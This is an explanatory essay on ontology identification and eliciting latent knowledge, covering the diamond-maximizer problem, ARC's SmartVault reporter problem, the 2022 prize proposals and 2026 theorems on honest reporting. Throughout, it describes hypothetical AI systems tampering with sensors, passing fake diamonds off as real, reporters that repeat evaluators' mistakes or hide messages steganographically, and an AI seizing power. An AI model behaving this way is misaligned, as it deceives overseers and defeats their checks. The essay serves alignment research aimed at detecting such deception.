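One of several lines of research that Arbital lists is a *transparent prior*, which restricts the agent to hypotheses in a language that people know how to read. The language could, for instance, describe objects, causal relations between them, and categories of similar objects, and still be general enough to account for any computable data. The hope is that the simplest hypothesis that fits the data would already include diamond in a long list of categories, and that a program could find and search that list.

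AIXI-atomic shows how this can fail. Its hypotheses have a readable format, but the best of them contains a computer that does the predicting in its own format. Any language general enough to describe a computer allows this. Yudkowsky notes the same risk for dynamic Bayesian networks, which might represent the world only by simulating another program that simulates the world. A transparent prior therefore works only if the world has a short, direct description in the chosen language, and the designers must choose the language before knowing whether it does.

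Even with a readable model, the agent needs a way to tell which category is diamond. It could search for a *structural description*. Yudkowsky's version looks for things made of six smaller things of one kind, six of another and six of a third, where each of the larger things is bound to four others like it in a tetrahedral arrangement. The agent could repeat this search whenever its model changed, so nobody would need to know the category's number in advance.

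However, the description has to be right about the physics. A chemist in 1900 could not have mentioned protons, and a future model might not represent them as separate objects. The description also settles questions its author may not have noticed. The three kinds of smaller things are evidently electrons, protons and neutrons, so Yudkowsky's description requires exactly six neutrons and excludes carbon-14, which his definition in *Diamond maximizer* includes.

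Another approach uses examples instead of descriptions. The designers label some images as pictures of diamonds, and the agent looks in its causal model for whatever causes those pictures. This needs no theory of what diamonds consist of. But every picture has many causes, including the light that enters the camera, the stone, the pressure that formed the stone underground, and the laws of physics. More varied examples would help, since pictures of diamonds grown in a laboratory would rule out geological pressure, but they would not easily rule out everything that merely looks like a diamond. Tampering with the camera can also be a cause, as in the network for the vault. If the labels depend only on how the pictures look, some pictures labelled "diamond" may come from a tampered camera.

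A stranger problem, which Arbital calls "Christiano's hack", concerns agents advanced enough to reason about distant superintelligences. A superintelligence might run many simulations of the agent, each with the same sensory data as the original. The agent can't tell whether it is the original or a copy. If it expects the copies to far outnumber the original, it will conclude that a simulation is the most probable cause of its sensory data, and the superintelligence can decide what that cause is. The scenario is speculative, but as with AIXI-atomic's giant computer, the best explanation of the data is something other than the objects the designers had in mind.

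A *multi-level map* is a model that describes the world at several levels of detail. An agent with limited computing power needs something like this anyway, since it can't track every atom in an aeroplane. If it has a high-level concept of diamond as a hard, sparkling material, its goal could refer to that concept even as its account of what the material consists of changes. Yudkowsky considers changes in how the agent represents diamonds the more urgent case, because he expects it to find more efficient representations long before it discovers new physics. The programmers' labels could stop working as a result.

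He knew of no formal theory of probability for such maps, even for a machine with infinite computing power. In his notes, he suggests starting with only two levels, perhaps using half adders, the simple circuits that add two bits and can be described either by their arithmetic or by their logic gates. The theory should let an agent fill in the lower level only where it needs to, and should work for many maps instead of one built by hand. Such a theory would still leave some questions open. The high-level concept may change too, and a goal tied to a diamond's hardness and brightness would include diamonds of carbon-14, which are as hard and bright as any other, whether or not anyone wanted that.

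The remaining suggestion is to *ask the programmers* which part of the model is meant when several could be diamond, which Yudkowsky prefers to having the agent pursue a weighted mixture of all of them. This looks like the right way to handle carbon-14, because it leaves the value judgement to people. But the agent must then know who the programmers are. If its instructions describe them as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it can no longer find the people who are supposed to correct it. The designers could instead define the answers as whatever arrives through a certain keyboard or microphone, but then the agent can gain by controlling the device, as in the example of the smiling faces.

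The agent might also try to influence the answer. If "diamond" means whatever the programmers will say it means, the agent can raise its score by persuading them to accept graphite. Yudkowsky therefore wants the agent to treat the boundaries of its goal as a fact about the past that its later actions can't change. He is more hopeful about systems that carry out limited tasks and use fixed, known algorithms. If their representations change slowly enough, programmers could inspect each change and update the goal themselves.

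Later formal work has approached the problem by changing what goals refer to. In Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, each hypothesis covers both physical states and computations, and different hypotheses can use different ontologies for the physical states. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations a physical universe runs. A goal about computations can then apply to a universe of atoms and to a universe of quantum fields without any translation between the two. This might suit goals about minds, if minds are computations, but it is less clear how it would apply to diamonds. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI (AXRP, 2022), wrote in a later review of the paper that she had made little progress on its open problems. She regards its monotonicity principle as the main difficulty. Under this principle an agent can't prefer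 that a computation not take place, but people do want to prevent suffering. Every solution she knows of has some strange philosophical consequence, though the theory is still her best guess.

### Christiano's objection

In comments on the Arbital page, Christiano argues that the problem is an artifact of the diamond example. Because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it. He considers this approach an obvious dead end for realistic goals, and an almost equally obvious one for diamonds.

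The serious proposals Christiano knew of were indirect. They define what the agent should do in terms of its perceptions, and let the agent learn what words refer to. If an agent has learned to recognize its programmers by sight and sound, its concept of them was never defined in terms of carbon atoms, so discovering quantum fields gives it no reason to lose track of them. Whatever process taught it the concept can do so again under the new physics. More likely, its beliefs about who the programmers are will adjust along with its other beliefs. Six months later, Christiano still considered this a serious concern, and added that Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), had independently made the same response. When Christiano pressed people at MIRI, they gave a subtler justification for the problem, which he had not seen in print.

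The objection succeeds against using AIXI-atomic to argue about AI in general. That agent fails because its designers fixed both its hypotheses and its utility function in terms of atoms, and few people would build a system that way. Human experience also supports Christiano. Chemists kept using the concept of carbon after the discovery of the nucleus, and jewellers did not have to learn quantum mechanics to keep working with diamonds. Yudkowsky partly agrees, since one lesson he draws from the problem is that nobody should write a utility function by hand.

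The best reply is that training an agent on perceptions does not determine which concept it learns. Suppose people train an agent with pictures and measurements of diamonds. Both "diamond" and "anything that produces these pictures and measurements" fit the examples. The process Christiano describes would preserve either concept when the agent's model of physics changes. If the agent has learned the second concept, its goal will be stable, but it will still make fake diamonds.

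Errors in the agent's beliefs also differ from errors in its goal. If the agent is wrong about who its programmers are, it will make bad predictions about what they say, and it can correct itself. But if its utility function refers to the wrong part of an accurate model, its predictions will be as good as before, so they won't reveal the error. The agent may know exactly what people mean by "diamond" and still pursue something else. Connecting the goal to that knowledge requires finding the knowledge in the model, which is the problem of unknown representation again. Later work on the pointers problem starts from this difficulty. Christiano accepts that there is "some real problem" in getting agents to care about things in the real world, but objects mainly to this way of describing and approaching it.

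Learning from examples also does not settle doubtful cases. If the examples contain no carbon-14, the agent will classify it according to whatever generalization its learning method produces. The discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises the question of where the missing information could come from if the right answer depends on human values and the examples are few and narrow. One participant points out that people learn each other's concepts from a handful of examples and can often tell when somebody else has understood. But people have similar senses and brains, and an agent's world model may have little in common with theirs.

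## Eliciting latent knowledge from a trained predictor

After the 2014 agenda, MIRI researchers wrote another, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), about systems that learn from data. Two of its eight topics lead towards the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

One problem is how to make a system pursue goals about its environment instead of its sensors. Suppose a system has to put food in a room. Its trainers place objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings, and a person in the room presses a button whenever there is food. The system could hold a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera, put a rock of the same weight on the scale and trick the person into pressing the button. This plan would fit the training data as well as putting real food in the room.

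Taylor and colleagues sketch a possible solution. The trainers put a real sandwich in the room and record the state $G$ that the system's world model is in at that moment. The system learns a function $\phi$ that compresses any state $S$ into a short list of numbers, and scores states by

$$U(S) = -\lVert \phi(S) - \phi(G) \rVert^2$$

so that states resembling $G$ score highest. If $\phi$ keeps whatever helps to predict future observations, the printed picture should end up far from $G$, because moving the camera would reveal the paper. But the system could also unplug its sensors and connect them to a simulated room with a sandwich in it, and then no later observation would reveal the difference. Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring $\phi$ to change slowly. Just before it plugs in the simulation, the system can still discover that there is no sandwich, so that moment is far from $G$,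 and a slow $\phi$ could not jump to $G$ in one step. A real sandwich can also arrive quickly, though, and they have no formal version that allows one jump and forbids the other.

The other topic is informed oversight, which is about how people can judge a system's work. A program that writes novels might copy an existing book and disguise the copying. Detecting this can be harder than doing it, so a judge who is cleverer than the program may still miss it. Christiano had suggested that a system should produce a report along with each action, such as a list of the books a novel borrows from. It is unclear what form such reports should take in general, or how to reward a system for reporting its own plagiarism.

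Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) combines the two topics, since the aim is to get reports of facts about the environment that the sensors don't show. Christiano and colleagues describe ontology identification as closely related work and say that MIRI's researchers were interested in the problem long before they were. Christiano had objected to posing it in terms of a diamond maximizer. The 2021 version differs in that the world model is a network trained by gradient descent and the questions have clear answers. Christiano and colleagues also use "ontology identification" more narrowly, for the case of ELK in which the predictor reasons with a probabilistic model and the difficulty is matching that model to a person's. They could not say whether this case made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty. The rest might come from predictors that learn or plan internally.

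### The vault and its reporter

The example is a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with a large number of sensors and moving parts. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI does it:

1. For each proposed sequence of actions, the predictor forecasts the camera footage.
2. People rate examples of predicted footage, and another model learns to predict their ratings.
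3. A planner searches through sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted footage has the best rating.

The planner selects plans whose footage looks good, and many of the plans it considers are too complicated for people to follow. Some protect the diamond, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, but both kinds get the same rating. More cameras would not rule this out, and Christiano and colleagues consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

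However, the predictor must represent the tampering in some way, because otherwise it could not predict what the camera will show afterwards. The reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation of what is happening, is meant to use this representation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If it answers honestly, the planner can reject every plan that loses the diamond, without anyone having to understand how the tampering would have worked.

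The obvious way to train a reporter is on cases that people can judge. A weak AI operates the vault, any tampering is clumsy enough to notice, and people answer questions about what happened. The hope is that a reporter trained on these answers will also be honest about cases that people cannot judge.

### Two reporters with the same training answers

Christiano and colleagues examine this hope by assuming that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks. The predictor's network might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. A person's network might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

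The direct translator is a reporter that goes through the predictor's nodes, finds the diamond, and sets the person's node to match. The human simulator takes only the predicted footage and the actions, and works out what a person would conclude from them. Their answers to "Is the diamond in the vault?" compare as follows:

| Case | Predicted footage | Direct translator | Human simulator | In training data |
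|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a screen that shows a picture of it | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

In the first section's small vault network, a person who sees a diamond on video is about 98% sure it is there. A human simulator based on that network gives the same 98% in the last case, even though the predictor's internal state includes the thief and the screen.

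The trainers leave out the last case because people would answer it wrongly. If it were included by mistake with the label "yes", training would favour the human simulator, which reproduces people's mistakes. With perfect labels, the two reporters have the same loss, and the data doesn't determine which one gradient descent will find. This gap became the subject of a theorem in 2026. If gradient descent finds the human simulator, the planner can again get the best result by fooling people.

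### The worst-case method

Christiano and colleagues test strategies on paper, as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way of training the reporter. The breaker describes a world in which this strategy might fail, including how the predictor works internally. The builder then says what an honest reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The strategy fails, and the builder needs another, unless the builder can show that the breaker's story is inconsistent or that training would find the honest reporter.

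The breaker's world can be unlikely as long as it is possible. Real networks are much messier than Bayesian networks, but a predictor could reason with a Bayesian network, so a strategy has to work for one that does. But the failure must be blatant. The predictor must be using the fact in question to make correct predictions, the system must be able to understand the question, and the answer must be clearly wrong. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a network knows. They argue that they don't need one yet, because every strategy so far fails in cases where the failure is indisputable.

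A solution must also be competitive, meaning it uses only a little more computation than training the predictor without a reporter. This requirement matters in several of the counterexamples.

The standard is this strict because a method that works only while AIs can't outsmart people might stop working suddenly, leaving no time to develop a replacement. Thought experiments are also much quicker than real ones. But the standard rules out strategies that might work for every network anyone actually builds. If somebody had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters in different ways and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. A human simulator is unlikely to report tampering that a person would miss, so one direct translator among the reporters could be enough to reveal it.

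### Better-informed evaluators

Some strategies try to provide labels that the human simulator gets wrong. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage truthfully. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds no sign of them and concludes that nothing happened. A reporter that imitates this observer gives a wrong answer in training.

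But training could also produce a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter matches the operator's labels as accurately as the direct translator does. It will still miss an attack that depends on physics no one knows, such as an obscure property of transistors that lets harmless-looking actions corrupt the camera's memory.

AI assistants could then help people learn the missing physics. Proposals for doing this safely include debate and iterated amplification, which both break hard questions into pieces that people can check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work, and base their counterexample on efficiency. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does, which might take far more compute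 to train. In general, gradient descent may find useful knowledge more efficiently than any process that people can follow, even with help. People would then never learn everything the predictor has learned with the compute available, and a reporter could imitate the best-informed people while missing whatever they don't understand.

The most ambitious strategy of this kind is imitative generalization, which uses machine learning to search for the change to people's world model that would make their predictions most accurate. If it worked, people could have a model as good as the predictor's. The counterexample is that the best model may not contain diamonds or robbers. People could use it to predict the footage, but they couldn't tell whether the diamond is in the room.

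### Ontology mismatch

This last counterexample is an ontology mismatch, and all of the later ones depend on one. In some mismatches, the predictor's concepts are at a lower or higher level than people's. It might model atoms where people think of solid objects and fluids, or use principles about how ideas spread to forecast what a society will do, without representing any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues are more worried about messy mismatches, in which the predictor's concepts are neither lower-level nor higher-level and may have no short explanation. They point to large language models, where researchers in 2021 recognized some of the internal computations but didn't recognize many others.

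Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to aliens who are simulating our universe giving us the simulation's code and a computer that can run it. Discovering the underlying rules by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the program running, people might locate themselves in it within a few years, and the right match between its variables and everyday life might be obvious once they saw it. Christiano and colleagues find this encouraging but don't count it as a solution, because they want to know how people would recognize the right match for any predictor.

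The same problem affects attempts to read a network's knowledge from its activations. If a single neuron tracked whether the diamond was in the room, anyone who found that neuron could read the answer from it. But in the worst case, the human concept is a function of so many activations that the function takes longer to describe than the predictor. A reporter, or a researcher looking for the concept, could then effectively make up the structure instead of finding it.

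### Penalties for complexity and computation time

If better labels can't separate the two reporters, the trainers could add a penalty to the loss that favours the direct translator, such as a penalty on complexity. The human simulator has to contain a complete model of how people reason, whereas the direct translator only needs to specify where each human concept is in the predictor. The direct translator is therefore simpler, as long as each concept is easy to specify.

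Christiano and colleagues show how this can fail with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The predictor simulates every cell. Imaginary people in this world see only how many cells are on in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and think in terms of objects with certain sizes and movements. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The length of the people's rules of thumb about how objects behave grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, describing the people takes less information than describing the translator.

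A penalty on computation time has a similar problem. Suppose the predictor has $10^{13}$ nodes and the answer to a question depends on one node in every thousand. The direct translator must examine 10 billion nodes, while the human simulator's work depends only on the size of the human model. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this penalty because the direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, while the human simulator must make its own. This helps only if the training questions require difficult inferences. Some inferences, such as decoding an encrypted message, are so difficult that neither reporter could make them, so the trainers would need questions that are hard for the human simulator and easy for the direct translator. Nobody had a reliable way to produce such questions, but the counterexample doesn't rule them out.

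A variation penalizes the reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. A direct translator can answer once the predictor has worked out that a thief takes the diamond, but a human simulator needs the footage, which the predictor computes later. The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and only later decides whether to steal. After the tampering, the predictor can already work out that people will think the diamond is safe, but not whether it will disappear. A reporter that answers as soon as it can predict what people will believe can therefore finish before a direct translator.

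Another penalty applies to reporters that would work with many different predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor and produces nonsense if somebody rearranges that predictor's internal nodes, whereas a human simulator keeps working as long as the footage looks the same. However, a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by checking whether it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise. This check is easy if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of simple physical laws might, even with a huge number of nodes.

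### Consistency checks

People might also be able to detect a human simulator by comparing its answers across many cases. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the vault stops a thief only 1% of the time, and a harmless-looking action, X, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, leads to successful tampering 49% of the time. People don't know about this effect and put the chance of tampering at 1%.

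When the vault performs X, the diamond looks safe about half of the time. A person watching considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations. The human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of the cases with X and a successful defence in about 25%. It reports both in only about 0.25%, although independence would predict about 6%. The direct translator reports tampering in 49%, a successful defence in 1% and both in about 0.5%, as independence predicts. The trainers could therefore penalize reporters whose explanations occur together much less often than independence predicts.

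In response, the breaker proposes a reporter that starts with the human simulator's answers and alters them until no suspicious patterns remain. To do this, it has to find where people's expectations are wrong. That would take a lot of computation if it had to run the whole predictor many times, but a model twice the size of the human one might reveal the same errors. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the human model, the extra computation is negligible. Christiano and colleagues say that this argument is far from conclusive and that some check might still make lying harder than telling the truth. But they doubt that consistency alone can be enough, because people often choose between equally consistent stories by preferring the simpler one. They believe de Blanc's procedure, which looks for the mapping that best reconciles two models' predictions, has a similar weakness.

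### Questions with unambiguous answers

Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to what they call narrow elicitation. The questions must already make sense to people, and the right answer must be clear to anyone who knows what happened. This excludes borderline cases that were important in the earlier work on ontology identification, such as whether a stone made of carbon-14 counts as a diamond. The reporter must still report when the pedestal is empty.

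The reason things look normal matters most. Suppose the predictor describes a chair as a set of constantly changing fields, with no object that stays the same from one minute to the next. If nobody has touched the chair, the reporter should still report that it is the same one. If somebody has replaced it with an identical-looking chair, it would be false to report that it looks the same because nothing happened to it, however we define a chair's identity. Similarly, if an AI assembles a strawberry from atoms, people may disagree about whether the result is a strawberry, but it would be false to report that it grew on a plant.

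The limit makes failures easier to recognize, and Christiano and colleagues also think narrow answers may be enough for safety. An AI that keeps people alive, healthy and in control could leave difficult questions about values to their future selves. If it is unclear whether the people in a predicted future are alive or well, something has already gone wrong, so the planner can reject the plan without deciding the borderline case.

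Subtle manipulation is a problem for this argument. Suppose someone watches a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world, and five years later decides to devote their life to making them. Every narrow question about those five years could have a reassuring answer. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing the futures that would have followed from many other advertisements that would have seemed equally acceptable beforehand. If the viewer cares about paperclips in only one of those futures, the AI should not treat that as the viewer's considered opinion.

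But the typical outcome is not always the right one. For example, most possible mixtures of gases might slowly drive people mad, which would make ordinary air the exception. So an AI would also need to recognize the conditions human judgement depends on and answer questions about futures that never happen. Christiano and colleagues leave these problems open, so their claim that narrow answers are enough is much less developed than the rest of their work.

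### Why a solution might matter, and who disagreed

Christiano and colleagues thought a worst-case solution would go far towards alignment because it would fill the largest gap in a broader plan. They illustrate the plan with Cakey, an AI whose developers train it to bake delicious cakes because this happens to be the most efficient way to produce intelligence. Once it is intelligent enough, Cakey seizes power and forces everyone to give its cakes top marks. To avoid this, the developers would use imitative generalization to obtain the knowledge that makes Cakey capable, without training an AI that pursues high marks. A solution to ELK would show which parts of that knowledge concern people and whether those people are safe. People could then score predicted futures on that basis, and the developers could train a new AI on the scores.

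Every step is speculative, but Christiano and colleagues looked for obstacles in the steps other than ELK and concluded that ELK contained much of the difficulty. The new AI might still behave well in training and seek power later. Christiano and colleagues expected techniques for ELK to help with this too, because in both cases training has to favour an honest system over a dishonest one with the same score.

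A more direct argument was that if AIs build a complicated factory in Tanzania and people can't find out whether it makes weapons that will kill them, they are in serious trouble. Nobody that Christiano and colleagues had spoken to thought it would be fine to leave such a problem unsolved, but people disagreed about whether it would arise. Some expected that reporters trained on easy questions would be honest about hard ones, or that some other practical method would work, and that severe ontology mismatches would never occur. Others accepted that superintelligent AIs might have the problem, but thought that people could rely on weaker AIs, whose work they could check, to solve alignment.

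The builder and breaker can't settle this dispute, because a counterexample shows only that a failure is possible. Many machine learning researchers were sceptical of theoretical alignment research for related reasons, and told Christiano and colleagues that it lacked good feedback and was too loosely connected to real risks. Christiano and colleagues shared many of these concerns, but replied that their game provides its own feedback, because a strategy or counterexample that nobody can make precise counts as a failure.

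Yudkowsky agreed about the basic problem but was more concerned about the data, because a person is always part of the process that produces the labels, and the best possible predictor of the labels will therefore model that person. Christiano and colleagues saw many promising ways to reduce or tolerate labelling errors. For example, the trainers could penalize an answer only if a person is confident that another answer is better. They thought that choosing between two reporters that both fit perfect data was more likely to be a fundamental obstacle.

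In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### The 2022 prize

Soon after publishing the problem, ARC invited other people to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that could handle every counterexample found so far, even if the breaker could later defeat it with a new one. The largest prize was for ideas that ARC hadn't considered and that were either especially promising or required a new idea to break.

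The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the judges evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals in total and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. No proposal received the full $50,000. The judges were impressed by the quality of the entries, but most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

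A popular proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more across situations that produce the same footage. If the diamond is missing in only one of two such situations, the direct translator gives different answers for them, while the human simulator gives the same answer for both. The proposal fails because a bad reporter can also vary its answers, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the footage.

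To prevent this, many entrants proposed to reward a reporter only if its answers are useful to another AI. In the most common version, the other AI uses the answers to guess the predictor's activations. True answers should help with this far more than random stories. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar's *ELK contest submission* (2022) won a prize for a strategy of this type. But a reporter can also hide information in its wording, for instance by using one of two synonyms to stand for a 1 and the other for a 0. This is a form of steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking material. A penalty on answers that vary too much would discourage some hidden messages, but according to the discussion of the proposal, it does not deal with steganography in general.

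Even if the trainers remove variations in wording and check that the answers are consistent, a reporter can encode messages in facts that people can't verify, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The trainers could avoid questions about the moon, but whenever tampering is possible, the footage leaves many relevant facts undetermined too. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that hiding messages this way might not always be computationally feasible, and gave prizes to proposals that could be defeated only by assuming that it was feasible.

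Another winning strategy was to penalize reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly, an intuition that Taylor and colleagues had also used. For example, a thief might put up the screen faster in each of a series of thefts, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator would then suddenly switch from reporting a theft to reporting a safe diamond, while the direct translator's answers would hardly change. However, a slight change is hard to define. If the predictor represents the world as a list of sentences, adding the word "not" is a small change to the list that describes a large change in the world.

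Other entrants proposed starting with a simple predictor, for which the direct translator is the simplest reporter, and updating the predictor and reporter in small steps. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest, because staying honest requires only small changes. But the predictor might learn an entirely new way of making predictions, as when a program that tracks moving objects in the Game of Life begins to simulate individual cells, and there may be no intermediate method between the two. Even if the new method has little influence at first, an honest reporter needs a complete new translation for it, and adding a human simulator for that part could be simpler.

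ARC had a counterexample to every family of winning proposals, so ELK remained unsolved in the worst case. Of the approaches in the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues had been most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. If the predictor represents a diamond as staying where it is from one minute to the next, a direct translator's answers are consistent because they reflect this regularity, whereas a human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that people will find plausible. Turning this contrast into a training method would require a precise account of what counts as a reason, which they did not have. ARC later released a paper on formalizing the presumption of independence, a problem it described as central to its approach to ELK. Its research also turned to mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for cases where a network produces a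 familiar output for an unusual reason.

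## Why correct training answers do not guarantee honest reports

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in every case that people can judge, so good answers in training don't reveal which one the trainers have. Christiano and colleagues argued this informally in 2021. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the argument with exact definitions and two theorems, which makes its assumptions easier to see.

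### Causal diagrams and the code-correctness example

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with two extra kinds of node. A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes, and the arrows into it come from what the agent can observe when making it. A utility node stands for the score that training is meant to raise.

They illustrate how evaluation can go wrong with an AI that reads pieces of code and answers whether each one is correct. The node $Y$ is whether the code is correct, $D$ is the AI's answer, and $E$ is the verdict of an evaluator such as a human engineer. $U$ is the reward, which is 1 if the AI's answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise. Arrows run to $U$ from $D$ and $E$ but not from $Y$, because developers can only base a reward on things they observe.

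When the code is simple, the engineer can see whether it works, so an arrow runs from $Y$ to $E$ and the engineer's verdict is always right. When the code has subtle faults, $Y$ is latent for the engineer, who has to guess. Moving from simple code to subtly faulty code changes the diagram's probability distributions. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if it earns the highest possible expected reward under each of them.

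In this setting, "latent" means hidden from the people asking the questions. The AI may observe a fact directly, or it may have the same data as they do and understand it better. In one example, a drone sends its operator the raw output of a laser scanner. The operator has every data point but can't make out any shapes, while the drone's AI can.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

An answer is truthful if it is true, so $D = y$ is truthful when $Y = y$. It is honest if it is the agent's own best guess. If $o$ is what the agent observes and $P_A$ is the probability in the agent's world model, the answer $y$ is honest when

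$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; P_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every alternative } \hat{y}$$

A football referee who relies on linesmen can be honest without being truthful. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time, a referee who repeats their calls will be wrong the other 1% of the time, but still honest. A referee who mistakenly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes might also make an honest error by overruling a correct call.

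The distinction matters because developers usually can't observe an AI's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty itself. They can reward true answers when they know the answers themselves. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent that is capable enough and whose observations determine the answer. Their proof uses Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem that an agent that makes nearly optimal choices under enough different distributions must have learned a close approximation of the environment's causal structure. If the observations determine $Y$, the correct model gives the true value a probability of 1. A close enough approximation gives it a probability above one half, so the agent's best guess is true.

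Rewarding truth also encourages honesty in less capable agents. A referee who gets a bonus for every correct call does best by reporting whatever seems most likely. This works only if someone always knows the correct call, and developers who want to elicit latent knowledge have no such person for the questions that matter most.

### Evaluators with predictable blind spots

According to one theorem, if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions is dishonest. Such an agent is an evaluation simulator, a broader term than "human simulator" because the evaluator could also be a machine.

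A mistake is learnable if, given what the AI observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the engineer always overlooks faults that only show up in leap years. An AI that spots such a fault can predict that the engineer will approve the code, so it gets a reward of 1 for calling the code correct and 0 for reporting the fault. The policy with the highest reward is then dishonest. If the engineer instead misjudges a random 10% of programs, honest answers get 0.9 on average and dishonest ones 0.1, so honesty still gets the most reward. When there are two possible answers and the AI can tell which is right, a mistake is learnable only if the engineer is wrong more than half the time on some kind of program that the AI can recognize.

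People have blind spots like this, so the condition is realistic. It is less realistic to require that the agent earn the highest possible reward. If leap-year faults occur in one program out of 10,000, an honest AI loses only 0.0001 of reward per program on average, and a real training run might never detect the difference. The proof also assumes that an answer affects nothing except the reward, but a planner that controls a vault acts on the answers it gets.

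### Faultless evaluation in training

The other theorem supposes that the developers avoid this problem by training only on code the engineer judges perfectly. If the engineer would make mistakes on some other distribution, and the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in training, the result may still be an evaluation simulator. The proof is short:

1. Define one utility function that pays 1 for the true answer and another that pays 1 for matching the evaluator.
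2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so the same answers are optimal for both.
3. Take an agent that matches the evaluator under every distribution. In training, it earns as much as an honest agent does.
4. An indifferent strategy may produce any agent that does this well, so it may produce this one.
5. On code where the engineer is wrong, the agent repeats the engineer's mistake.

The same reasoning shows that an indifferent strategy may produce an honest agent. The theorem establishes only that honesty is not guaranteed, not how likely it is, so it would still hold if 999 out of 1,000 training runs produced honest agents.

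The theorem depends mainly on the premise of indifference, which the paper's abstract omits. According to the abstract, no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But gradient descent can reach one agent far more easily than another that earns the same reward. The penalties for complexity and computation time in the 2021 report were attempts to make training favour the direct translator in such cases. Friedl and colleagues also define indifference relative to what the developers know: a strategy is indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it may produce either. If developers learned more about how training generalizes, the theorem could therefore stop applying to a method even though the method had not changed.

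There is some evidence about how such ties turn out. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2023 in which strong models learned from the answers of weaker ones. The strong models copied some of their teachers' errors but avoided others, perhaps because the right answer was already a simple idea for them. This is encouraging for average performance but falls well short of guaranteeing honest reports.

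Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that each question refers clearly to one of them, which sets ontology mismatch aside. They ask what an honest answer would be if the question were about a variable with no counterpart in the agent's world model. The assumption makes the negative result more striking, since an agent that has a variable for the diamond could still learn to repeat what people believe about it. But looking inside the system is also most promising in this case, because there is a definite variable to find, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback.

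The agent is asked for a single best guess rather than probabilities. Statisticians have scoring rules under which a weather forecaster does best by reporting the probabilities they believe. These rules score each forecast once the weather is known, but eliciting latent knowledge requires a system that stays honest when nobody can score its answer.

### Could a guarantee exist at all?

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a 2022 response to ARC's report, approaches the subject from the opposite direction. It supposes that somebody has a method with a guarantee and asks what else would follow. Its premises are roughly these:

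1. The question has a correct yes-or-no answer in every case under consideration.
2. People can recognize a set of easy cases and answer all of them correctly.
3. Given those answers and a suitable predictor, the method finds a reporter that never answers yes when the truth is no. It may wrongly answer no.
4. The reporter answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.
5. As long as some cases remain, people can train another suitable predictor, perhaps by having it predict something else, such as the bottom half of each video frame from the top half.

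A predictor is suitable if some simple function of its internal computation would give a reporter with the properties in premises 3 and 4. Since every yes is correct, people can add the newly answered cases to the easy set, train another predictor and apply the method again. If a group of reporters answers yes whenever any member does, its yes answers will also be correct. By premise 5, there is no reason for the process to stop before it covers every case. The authors do not prove that it will cover them all, but if it did, a small set of plain factual answers would have produced an oracle for all cases, however strange.

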